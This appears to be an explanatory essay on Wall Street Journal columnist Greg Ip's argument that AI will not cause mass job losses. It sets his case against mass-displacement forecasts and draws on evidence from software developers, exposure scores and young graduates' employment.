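# Greg Ip on AI's effects on jobs, wages and entry-level workers

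## Ip's argument and the view he opposes

Greg Ip is the chief economics commentator of The Wall Street Journal and writes its weekly Capital Account column. He has argued in the Journal since 2017 that automation creates more work than it destroys. In 2026 he applied that argument to artificial intelligence, which can now draft, calculate, write code and carry out long office tasks with little supervision. His opponents hold the mass-displacement view, which is that AI will remove white-collar jobs faster than the economy can replace them. Technology executives and investors have made the best-known versions of this argument.

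Ip joined the Journal in 1996 and has worked there ever since, except between 2008 and 2015, when he was US economics editor of The Economist, according to *Greg Ip*, a profile from Drexel University's LeBow business school. His early writing on automation concerned shops and warehouses. In *Workers: Fear Not the Robot Apocalypse*, Ip (2017) reported from an Amazon warehouse in Fall River, Massachusetts, and argued that companies seldom automate just to make the same thing for less. He argued that they offer something new or better, customers buy more of it, and the companies hire. A 2023 Journal column, which the University of Pennsylvania listed in Penn Today's *The robots have finally come for my job*, reported a study that counted journalists among the workers most vulnerable to AI. Ip (2026) stated his position most fully in *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now*,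 published on 27 February 2026, which argued that theory, history and current data all make a recession driven by AI job losses unlikely. That argument concerns the number of jobs. He has also reported that AI could shift income from workers to owners of capital, which could happen even if everyone stayed employed.

### Displacement and complement

Displacement is the loss of work when a machine takes over tasks that employers used to pay people to do. A complement is a technology that makes a worker more productive at their remaining tasks, which can raise demand for that worker. The same software can take over some of the tasks in a job and make the worker more productive at the rest.

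A junior analyst in an economics office might collect figures, draw charts, write a first summary, and help her boss work out which numbers matter. AI can do the first three tasks in minutes. If the office wants as many reports as before, it needs fewer analysts, and some lose their jobs. But the software makes the analyst worth more if cheaper reports lead clients to order more of them, or if she uses the time saved to work on harder questions that clients will pay to have answered. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) gives the example of its own author, who checks many more cited articles now that the internet has made them so much easier to look up. The post also points out that telephone switchboard operators did not benefit from technology in this way.

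Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did in his time. If the council produced only as much as it did then, about 25 jobs would go. To keep all 35 people busy, it would need a use for roughly three and a half times as much analysis. Furman considers what the office should do next a more important question than whether AI could reproduce its past work. The number of analysts who keep their jobs depends on demand for analysis as well as the quality of the software, and much of the disagreement between Ip and his opponents is about demand across the whole economy.

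### The case for mass displacement

Matt Shumer, the chief executive of a small AI company called OthersideAI, argues that AI will leave displaced workers with fewer kinds of work to move into than earlier technologies did. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) calls AI "a general substitute for cognitive work". When factories automated, a worker could retrain for an office job, and when the internet took trade from shops, people moved into logistics. Those technologies affected only some kinds of work. Shumer argues that AI is improving at most kinds of mental work at the same time, so a paralegal who retrains as a bookkeeper may find that AI can do that job too. He concludes that no job done on a computer is safe in the medium term, though he expects work that depends on personal trust, physical presence or legal accountability to last longer.

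Shumer's main evidence is his own working week. He describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours, and comes back to a finished program that the AI has already tested. This is a credible account of what AI could do in February 2026, and the models have improved since. It is weaker evidence about employment. Shumer still runs his company and decides what to build, so the technology has complemented his work. The people at risk are the programmers he and employers like him no longer need to hire, and the essay contains no count of them.

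In *The AI Labor Debate*, Teddy Tawil (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reconstructs the position more carefully from three premises: within a decade or so AI will be able to do most of the tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will adopt it quickly and lay people off, and new jobs will not make up for the jobs lost. The evidence is strongest for the first premise. Tawil cites GDPval, an OpenAI test built from tasks that take experienced professionals seven hours on average. Expert judges compared the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, with that of human professionals on 220 of those tasks and rated the model's work as equal or better 83 percent of the time.

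People who predict mass displacement can support their premise about adoption by citing Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, who cut 4,000 jobs and gave AI as his reason. The cuts show that a large employer will act on the belief that AI can replace staff, but they are weak evidence that the belief is true, since an executive has a strong incentive to describe layoffs as progress. They also don't show whether the 4,000 people found other work.

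Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supplied the numbers that most people quote. In 2025, Nate Weisberg recalls in Washington Monthly, he warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10 or 20 percent. Tawil quotes him as saying he would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully offsetting the losses. He argues that earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors, and left people obvious things to do, such as feeding and running the machines. AI has advanced in a few years, threatens junior staff in many fields at once, and keeps overcoming the weaknesses that might have left work for people. This argument is better than Shumer's because it does not require AI to do everything. Even if new jobs eventually appear, they could come too late for the people who needed them.

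By the graduation season of 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI were conceding that the wipeout might not happen. Washington Monthly connects this change of tone with the stock market listings their companies were then preparing. In July, Amodei's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. Lichtenberg (2026) reported this in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. That headline overstates the case, because Amodei's forecast runs until 2030 and finding no significant effect by mid-2026 rules out only the fastest version of it.

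### From layoffs to a financial crisis

None of this explains why job losses in offices should bring down the rest of the economy. The investment research firm Citrini Research tried to explain it in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published on 22 February 2026. The paper is written as a memo from June 2028, with US unemployment at 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. The firm calls it a scenario, not a prediction.

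The trouble starts in software, where coding agents become good enough that corporate customers can threaten to build their own versions of the programs they rent, and vendors have to cut prices. The vendors then cut staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers are doing the same, and because vendors charge by the user, a client that cuts 15 percent of its workforce cancels 15 percent of its licenses. Each company is acting sensibly, but their combined spending pays for better AI, which makes more layoffs possible, and the practice spreads to every business with a large office payroll.

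Consumer spending falls next. The laid-off professionals find work, but at much lower pay. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and many others like her push down wages for existing drivers. People who still have office jobs are frightened and save more. By the memo's figures, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending, so a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. Household savings hide the damage for two or three quarters. By the second quarter of 2027 the economy is in recession, and companies with falling sales buy even more AI to protect their margins.

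The losses then reach lenders. Private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system, have financed many buyouts of software firms on the assumption that subscription revenue would continue. Those loans begin to default in the third quarter of 2027. Much of the money lent came from the annuity savings of ordinary households, which life insurers had put into private credit. Regulators demand that the insurers hold more capital against these assets, but the insurers can't raise it or sell the assets on decent terms, and the markets crash in November 2027.

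Housing is the last link in the memo's chain of events. The US mortgage market is worth about $13 trillion, and lenders assumed that well-paid borrowers would stay well paid. By June 2028, San Francisco home prices have fallen 11 percent in a year, and early delinquencies are rising in districts full of technology and finance workers. The memo's narrator fears a full mortgage crisis within months. Federal tax receipts are 12 percent below projections, while more households need support.

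Most recessions correct themselves as companies run down their surplus stock and reorder, or as interest rates fall and building picks up. CitriniResearch's central claim is that a recession caused by AI would have "no natural brake", because AI would keep getting better and cheaper however badly the economy did. It argues that cheap credit could help banks but would not make analysts' skills scarce again.

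### Ip's reply

The memo unsettled Wall Street. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities responded with macroeconomic arguments, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Ip's column came out the day after Lichtenberg's report. He begins by conceding that new technology always causes some people to lose their jobs because it can easily replace their skills. He argues that three other effects more than make up for this loss.

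Ip describes three ways new technology helps workers. The first is the complement effect, in which some of the workers who keep their jobs become more productive and earn more. The second is that the technology makes new businesses possible, and those businesses hire. The third is that when technology makes some goods and services cheaper, households spend the savings on other things, which other people must produce. Ip supports these points with cases from spreadsheets to translation software, and with the continued growth in the number of software developers.

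Ip bases these arguments on a more general claim, that the money employers or consumers save when AI eliminates a job "gets spent on something else". This directly contradicts CitriniResearch's story, in which every dollar saved on staff goes into AI and leads to more layoffs.

The memo's own figures support Ip on this point. Its typical company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Of the $30 million cut from payroll, $15 million has gone to AI. The other $15 million has gone to customers as lower prices or to the owners as profit, but CitriniResearch does not trace it further. In the memo's scenario, AI shopping agents also cut the commission of a home buyer's agent from as much as 3 percent to under 1 percent and remove fees from insurance and card payments. CitriniResearch counts the middlemen's lost revenue as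 damage, but the people who used to pay those fees now keep the money, which is Ip's price effect.

CitriniResearch calls the supposed leak "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. Machines buy nothing, as CitriniResearch says in its memo, but their owners receive the income and can spend it. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labor economist Guy Berger (2026) asks forecasters who expect both very rapid growth and mass unemployment what all the new capacity would be used for. If nobody is buying the output, it is hard to see why companies would keep expanding it.

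The money does go somewhere. But Ip's conclusion follows only if the money is spent soon and pays for work that the displaced people can do, and neither is guaranteed.

The timing can fail because the people who gain from the savings differ from the people who lose. A laid-off analyst had been spending most of her salary. If that money goes to shareholders who are already rich, more of it will stay in financial assets, and total demand will fall unless someone else borrows and spends. Governments and central banks have tools to counter such a shortfall, which is a good reason to doubt that the spiral could not be stopped. But the tools take time, and white-collar layoffs on Amodei's schedule would test them severely.

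Employment also depends on what the money buys, and CitriniResearch expects much of it to go into data centers. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, considers a large AI campus that costs about $8.2 billion and employs between 50 and 150 people once it is running. American industry has about $700,000 of fixed assets for each worker, so the same sum invested elsewhere would on average support more than 10,000 jobs. Data centers support around one percent as many. The comparison overstates the immediate loss because it leaves out the temporary work of building the campus and making its equipment. It still weakens the idea that all spending is equally good for employment, especially as Krugman argues that data centers have so far replaced other investment rather than added to it.

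The same weakness appears in a smaller case Tawil imagines, a shop where four self-checkout kiosks and one supervisor replace four cashiers. Output per worker rises, employment in the shop falls, and if people buy no more groceries than before, the shop has no work for the other three. Their next jobs depend on the shop passing its savings on to shoppers, and on shoppers spending the money on something a former cashier can provide.

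Ip acknowledged this problem in his 2017 column, conceding that the people who lose their jobs to automation are seldom the ones new industries hire. He visited Fall River, where Belinda Duperre lost her job selling jewelry when a Sam's Club store closed in early 2016. By that autumn she was packing boxes for Amazon at $2 an hour more. But automation and outsourcing had helped cut the town's manufacturing jobs from 20,000 in 1991 to fewer than 4,000 in 2015, and Ip reported that no one there could remember a bigger job-creating event than Amazon's arrival. A mill worker laid off in the 1990s would have waited some twenty years for one of those new jobs.

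Office jobs are spread across the country, which gives some reason to expect that losing them to AI would cause less distress than Chinese imports did in the early 2000s. In Conversable Economist's *AI and Jobs Interview with David Autor* (2026), the economist David Autor points out that those imports hit particular southern towns that made clothing and furniture, and could devastate a whole community at once. The country has lost millions of clerical jobs over several decades with much less distress, he says, partly because "there was never a clerical capital of the United States". Office workers displaced by AI would mostly live in places where other employers are still hiring. This answers the worry about stranded towns, but not Shumer's argument that displaced workers are stuck because the jobs they could retrain for are being automated too. Berger forecasts no persistent mass unemployment,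 which he defines as something on the scale of 2009 to 2013 or worse and lasting longer, but he does expect painful and sometimes rapid upheaval, with lower wages for many of the workers affected.

### The dangers Ip accepts

Ip does not expect AI to start a recession by putting people out of work, but he accepts that a recession with another cause could lead employers to speed up the job cuts that AI makes possible. The labor market of late 2026 makes this easy to imagine. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that the AI layoffs many had predicted for the year did not come. Goldman Sachs regards them as merely delayed and expects companies to keep hiring and firing little for another year. Skeptics in the same article say that bosses keep people on for reasons that have little to do with output. Employers can more easily keep workers for such reasons while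 sales are good.

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Slower hiring is fairly painless for people with jobs, but a recession would push many of them into a market with few openings. Ip's argument that savings fund new jobs is also weakest in a recession, because companies that cut payroll then tend to hold on to the cash or pay down debt until confidence returns.

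The other danger he accepts is a collapse in AI investment like the bust that followed the internet boom in 2001. Jobs would disappear because investors had stopped paying for data centers, even if AI had replaced nobody. This is nearly the opposite of CitriniResearch's scenario, in which chipmakers keep reporting record sales while the rest of the economy suffers. Construction crews and equipment suppliers would lose work first, since a finished data center employs so few people. PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026) reported that US employment rose by 165,000 in October, and that revisions added another 84,000 jobs to August and September, at a time when doubts about the boom were growing. Good monthly figures do little to rule out such a bust, because builders and suppliers stay on the payroll until the orders stop.

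## Whether past automation is a guide to AI

Ip also makes a narrower claim than his point about savings flowing to the rest of the economy: automation can raise employment in the industry that automates. He relies on James Bessen, an economist at Boston University School of Law. In Bessen's account, when a machine cuts the labor needed for each unit of a product, competition lowers the price and people buy more. If sales rise enough, the industry needs more workers than before.

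Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Demand is elastic when that figure is above one, and total spending on the product rises as it gets cheaper. Demand is inelastic when the figure is below one, and total spending falls.

### Elastic demand

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) puts the argument into a short model. Output is A × L, where L is the number of workers and A is output per worker. If labor is the only cost and firms compete, the price is the wage divided by A. Employment is then the quantity customers want at that price, divided by A, so a 1 percent rise in A changes employment by about (ε − 1) percent, where ε is the elasticity of demand.

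Suppose that wages stay the same, firms pass all their savings on to customers, and a new machine halves the labor needed for each unit, so the price also halves. With an elasticity of demand of 1.5, output rises to 2.83 times its old level (2 to the power 1.5). Since each unit needs half as much labor, employment rises 41 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to only 1.41 times its old level, and employment falls 29 percent.

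Elasticity also changes as a product gets cheaper. Bessen explains this by the different uses people have for a product such as cloth. People will buy a first set of clothes at almost any price, but curtains only when cloth is cheap. When the price is high, most uses are too expensive, and a price cut makes many of them affordable. Once people have nearly all the cloth they can use, further price cuts increase demand very little.

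Suppose the possible uses of a product are spread evenly in value between nothing and $100. At a price of $80, customers buy for the 20 percent of uses worth more than that. If technology halves both the labor needed per unit and the price, to $40, they buy for 60 percent. Output triples, so employment rises by half. If an equal improvement halves the price again, to $20, purchases rise only to 80 percent of uses, and employment falls by a third, back to where it started.

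Bessen fitted a model of this kind to two centuries of data on three American industries. His estimates of elasticity, which he calls very rough, fall from well above one to almost zero.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The history of textiles, one of Ip's examples, supports his argument for about a century. Output per worker in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold during the 1800s, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and mill employment soared. Demand then became saturated, and employment fell. American mills weaving broad fabrics employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for some of those losses, especially from the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline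 in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

The model assumes that machines take over only part of the work. If AI does all of it, extra demand for the product creates no jobs in making it. Bessen thought this would be rare, because he found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely due to automation. He also limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years, partly because AI at the time failed badly at many human tasks. AI has improved so much since 2019 that this reason is now much weaker.

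### What happened to the workers

Ip's best-known example is the spreadsheet. After it arrived, the number of bookkeepers fell, while the numbers of accountants and financial analysts grew. Calculations that had taken days became cheap, and businesses' demand for financial analysis rose. The example doesn't show that the bookkeepers became analysts, which would have been a hard move for a clerk in her fifties.

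Bank tellers are a weaker example of a job surviving automation than they used to be. In 2017, City Journal reported Bessen's finding that the number of tellers rose for three decades after the cash machine was introduced. Cash machines helped banks open more branches, and tellers moved into sales and customer service. But deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, so the machines only partly explain the rise. In 2007 tellers would still have seemed safe, but their number has since fallen steeply as customers have moved to banking online and on their phones. The cash machine took over one of a teller's tasks but left customers a reason to visit the branch, which the phone has largely removed.

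Radiologists are a closer parallel because the technology is AI itself. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* reports that they are in greater demand than ever, although Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, predicted that algorithms would soon displace all of them. This is good evidence that software can match people at a central task without eliminating the occupation, but weaker evidence about occupations in which one such task makes up nearly all of the work.

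Ip reports that the number of translators and interpreters has risen 73 percent since 2006, despite machine translation, but his figure covers only employees. According to Slator, a news site for the language industry, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the occupation had about 78,300 jobs in 2023, and nearly a third of those workers were self-employed. Freelancers are the easiest to stop using, since a client only has to stop sending them documents. Ip's figure also combines translators with interpreters, some of whom work face to face in hospitals. In April 2025 the bureau lowered its outlook for the occupation. The 73 percent rise shows that machine translation had not already wiped out the profession, but it doesn't show how people who translate written text for a living are doing now.

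Ip's list leaves out some jobs that automation eliminated or greatly reduced. The United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950, according to Conversable Economist, and the job then disappeared. Americans made far more telephone calls after 1950, but automatic exchanges connected them without operators. Tractors greatly reduced the number of farmers, and factory production did the same to village blacksmiths. Bessen's census count can miss losses like these, because an occupation that has shrunk to a tiny fraction of its former size still counts as a survivor.

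### Software developers

Software is the best test of Ip's argument on AI because people who write software adopted AI early and use it heavily. In his February column, he reported that employment of software developers had risen 5 percent in the year to January 2026. Employment of programmers, a smaller group who mainly turn other people's designs into code, fell slightly. Spending on software rose 11 percent.

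The spending figure may not reflect elastic demand. Elasticity describes how customers respond to a lower price when nothing else changes, but much else was changing. Suppose the price of software fell by 10 percent and the elasticity was 0.5. Spending would fall by about 5 percent. If a boom in AI investment also made companies want 17 percent more software at any given price, spending would instead rise by about 11 percent. The jobs would then depend on the boom continuing. Some of the extra money may also go to computing power and AI subscriptions instead of developers' salaries.

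In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) counts a record 2.5 million US developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. After adjusting for prices, Bessen finds that software output per developer grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year, and Bessen concludes that demand is growing faster than productivity.

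Ip is right that productivity and employment rose together. But he calculates productivity by dividing output by the number of developers, so output must grow faster than productivity whenever the number of developers grows. Comparing the two therefore shows only that employment rose, not why customers bought more software. His longer-run figures are more persuasive. Output per developer rose 150 percent between 2003 and 2025 without shrinking the occupation, so it is hard to see why a further 50 percent gain would shrink it.

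In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) found that job growth has slowed in a wider group of coding-intensive occupations, which make up about 3.7 percent of US employment. The number of these jobs grew by almost 5 percent a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1 percent a year since. To check whether weakness in the industries that employ coders explained the slowdown, they calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of coders on its staff. Even with this adjustment, growth was about 3 percentage points a year lower than before.

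Coding jobs are still increasing, but much more slowly, and the cause seems to be specific to coders. AI is an obvious candidate, but the timing is a problem because the slowdown began in late 2022, when the main coding tools only suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Crane and Soto also point out that demand is likely to be more elastic in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products.

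AI agents can now write whole programs, but this has raised the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits, which are saved batches of changes to code. They worked on 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, which are versions packaged for use.

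If customers wanted no more software than before, a 180 percent increase in output per developer would make about 64 percent of developers unnecessary, while a 30 percent increase would make about 23 percent unnecessary. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between the two increases to the work people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck in records from 718 companies. After these firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

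This bottleneck protects developers for now, and to that extent it supports Ip, but another of the study's findings does not. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The study leaves out software that companies buy or build for their own use, where unmet demand could be much greater, so it doesn't show whether demand for software as a whole is elastic.

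Employment figures since Ip's column are mixed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 6.71 million people in computer and mathematical occupations in 2025, up from 6.39 million in 2024, though the two years aren't strictly comparable because the method changed. In June 2026 the bureau's former head, Erika McEntarfer, said the number of software developer jobs was still growing, according to HRD's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it*. A broader measure, information technology jobs, rose only 0.28 percent in the year to August, according to TechServe Alliance's *IT employment shows little movement*. Young developers have done much worse than developers as a whole.

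The information sector lost 109,000 jobs in the year to November, according to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), but this sector also includes film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies. About a third of coders work for computer design and services firms, which the government counts under professional services, and that larger sector gained 197,000 jobs over the same year. The information sector's losses are therefore a poor guide to the number of developers. Together, the figures show that growth in software jobs has slowed sharply, with no sign yet of a collapse.

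### When one industry shrinks

Ip argues that even if AI did cut employment in software or finance, the rest of the economy could absorb the loss. He cites three slumps during which total US employment grew: manufacturing after 2001, oil and gas after 2014, and retail from 2017 to 2019. Automation was only one cause of these slumps, since factories also faced Chinese competition, oil producers faced a collapse in prices, and shops lost customers to the internet. The cases are still relevant because Ip needs to show that the economy can replace lost jobs, whatever the cause. Replacement was slow after the manufacturing slump, however, and total employment did not begin a sustained recovery until 2003.

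White-collar work since 2023 fits this pattern so far. Irwin and Brown report that it has lost about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the loss. White-collar work still accounts for about 32 million jobs, far more than any group in Ip's examples, so a serious decline would be harder to offset. Overall job growth has also weakened. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, though unemployment fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

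National totals can also hide lasting damage. Autor and the economists David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied how the places most exposed to Chinese imports fared through 2019. The surge in imports had leveled off around 2010, but in 2019 those places still had lower employment rates and incomes than they would have had without it. Few of the people who lost factory jobs moved to where work was growing. Total national employment grew over the same period, so Ip's claim and this finding can both be true.

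### Whether AI is too general or too fast

A bookkeeper in the 1980s could look for office work that a spreadsheet could not do. Shumer objects that AI is learning that work too. If he is right, the number of openings elsewhere in the economy matters less than whether AI can do those jobs.

Recent hiring is better evidence that jobs will remain than that displaced workers will be able to take them. Wolf Street reports that health care and social assistance added 470,500 jobs in the year to November, manufacturing 104,000 and construction 93,000. Data center construction contributed to the last two gains. Most of the work in these sectors must be done in person, which Shumer himself expects to protect jobs for longer. Finance and real estate lost 103,000 jobs over the same year. An insurance analyst could become a nurse, but she would need years of training and might have to start again near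 the bottom of the pay scale.

AI may also differ from earlier technologies in how fast it improves. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures progress by how long the tasks that models can complete would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the best models succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached as much as 27 hours, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Its tests are mostly software tasks, many with answers that can be checked automatically. A model that fails half the time also needs someone to catch its failures, so a 27-hour result does not mean an employer can do without the person who used to do the work.

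In Bessen's model, faster improvement creates jobs faster when demand is elastic and AI does only part of the work. But prices also fall sooner to the point where customers have all they want, and employment then declines. The cotton industry took more than a century to reach that point, so most mill workers had time to finish their careers. If AI took legal research or bookkeeping through the same cycle in ten years, people who trained during the expansion would lose their jobs in the decline.

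Ip replies that companies are cautious about new technology and consumers are slow to change their habits, so the economy will not change as fast as the models improve. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make this case more fully in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organizations will determine how soon it affects the economy. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which make up much of office work.

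Autor told an interviewer in January 2026 that at least half of workers were already using AI in their jobs, many without their employer's knowledge, as Conversable Economist reports. But an analyst who quietly uses a chatbot to write her summaries faster doesn't change how many analysts her firm employs. For that number to change, a manager has to reorganize the work and trust the result. The software studies support Ip, because human review has held back most of the gain even in the occupation that took up AI earliest. Review will protect jobs only as long as companies need people to do it. If AI becomes good enough to check its own code, the 180 percent rise in coding could lead to a similar rise in finished software, and developers' jobs would then depend on whether customers wanted that much more of it.

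## Exposure studies and the job market for young graduates

The slowdown in software hiring has mainly affected young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and September 2025, while the number of older developers kept growing. Ip cited their study in his February 2026 column, along with the objection that higher interest rates could explain the decline. To test whether AI is responsible, economists compare occupations with high and low exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up.

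### How an exposure score works

One of the most widely used exposure scores comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started with O*NET, a Labor Department database that divides about a thousand occupations into 19,265 tasks. They counted a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality.

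Human raters and GPT-4 each sorted the tasks into those with no exposure, those that a chatbot alone could help workers do in half the time, and those that would also need extra software built around the model to save that much time. The main score gives full weight to the chatbot tasks and half weight to those that need extra software. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, with two in the chatbot group and four in the extra-software group. Its main score is 40 percent. A stricter version that counts only the chatbot tasks gives 20 percent, and a looser one that counts all six in full gives 60 percent.

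By the main score, about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19 percent were in those where at least half were. A language model alone could speed up about 15 percent of all tasks. With added software, the figure rose to between 47 and 56 percent. Exposure was generally higher in occupations that paid better or required a degree, especially where the work involved writing or programming.

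The exposure score measures time saved, which employers can use in different ways. Suppose a reporter spends half her week transcribing interviews and rewriting press releases, and AI halves the time this takes, saving her a quarter of her week. A newspaper with 40 such reporters could publish the same amount with 30, or keep all 40 and investigate more stories. AI displaces reporters in the first case and complements them in the second, but the exposure score is the same. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish between the two.

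Ip's 2023 column on his own trade drew on this research. Besides journalists, the most vulnerable occupations included mathematicians, interpreters and web designers, according to Penn Today. The column is now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers were judging what AI could do around the time GPT-4 appeared. Their list has held up better as a guide to AI's abilities than to employment. Furman now names mathematicians among the academics whose work AI threatens most, but Ip's 2026 column cited translators and interpreters as an occupation that had grown despite automation.

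### Unemployment among recent graduates

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York counts people aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree or higher as recent graduates. Their unemployment rate was 4.8 percent in 2025, compared with 4 percent for all workers, according to New York Fed figures in *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026). By June 2026 the rates were 5.7 and 4.1 percent, according to *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (Gaines, 2026), so the gap had doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points.

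Recent graduates lost their advantage in unemployment rates before ChatGPT existed. In the 1990s and early 2000s they usually had lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole, according to Conversable Economist. Just before the pandemic the two rates were about equal, and since then the graduates' rate has been higher. Generative AI can't explain why the gap opened, though it could explain some of the later widening. Graduates still have lower unemployment than their age group as a whole, which had a rate of 7.4 percent in the 2025 figures.

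In 2025 the Journal published a feature by reporters other than Ip, headlined "AI Is Wrecking an Already Fragile Job Market for College Graduates".

### The Canaries study

Unemployment rates don't show which occupations have stopped hiring young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, economists at Stanford, looked for them in records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They followed full-time employees at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to September 2025. The sample had between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, including at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25. The government's monthly household survey covers about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to track young workers in particular occupations reliably.

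The economists divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the main score from *GPTs are GPTs*. In the two most exposed groups, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 6 percent between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of those aged 35 to 49 rose more than 8 percent. In the three least exposed groups, employment grew by 5 to 13 percent, and it grew about as much for young workers as for everyone else. Base pay followed similar trends across age and exposure groups.

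To distinguish between AI replacing workers and AI helping them, they used Anthropic's analysis of several million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic classes a conversation as automating if the user mostly hands the task over, and as augmenting if the user works on it with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something. Young people's employment fell in the occupations with the most automating use. In those with the most augmenting use, it grew about as fast as in any other occupations. This pattern is consistent with AI displacing junior workers, but the conversations are evidence of how people used one chatbot, not of what their employers did with it.

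Ip cites the 6 percent fall in the number of young people working in the two most exposed groups, while the paper's abstract gives a 16 percent relative decline. The 16 percent figure compares young workers in the most exposed group with those in the least exposed group and adjusts for changes in each firm's overall hiring. A relative decline can be much larger than the actual loss of jobs when the comparison group is growing. If exposed jobs fall from 100 to 94 while other jobs rise from 100 to 110, the exposed jobs end up about 15 percent behind.

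Ip's figure is now out of date. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, extended the data to June 2026. From November 2022 to that date, young people's employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. That left young workers in exposed jobs 19 percent behind, compared with 15 percent on the same measure a year earlier. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The economists found no widespread job losses across the economy, which supports Ip's main claim.

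### Interest rates or AI

Iscenko and Curto Millet give the most detailed version of the interest-rate objection. Both work for Google, which has a commercial interest in the answer, but their argument about timing is strong. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April and fell sharply for the rest of the year. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November.

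Nearly half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch its corporate version of ChatGPT, which had the data protection that large companies wanted, until August 2023. It is hard to believe that companies across the country had reorganized their work around a new and unreliable chatbot by June.

A general hiring freeze can also look like a problem specific to the young. If an occupation had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hired nobody for a year but laid nobody off, employment at ages 22 to 25 would fall by a quarter. The 25-year-olds would turn 26 and leave that group, and no new 22-year-olds would replace them. Older groups would keep their numbers because younger colleagues would age into them. Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that postings for junior and senior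 jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022. If AI were replacing only junior staff, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones.

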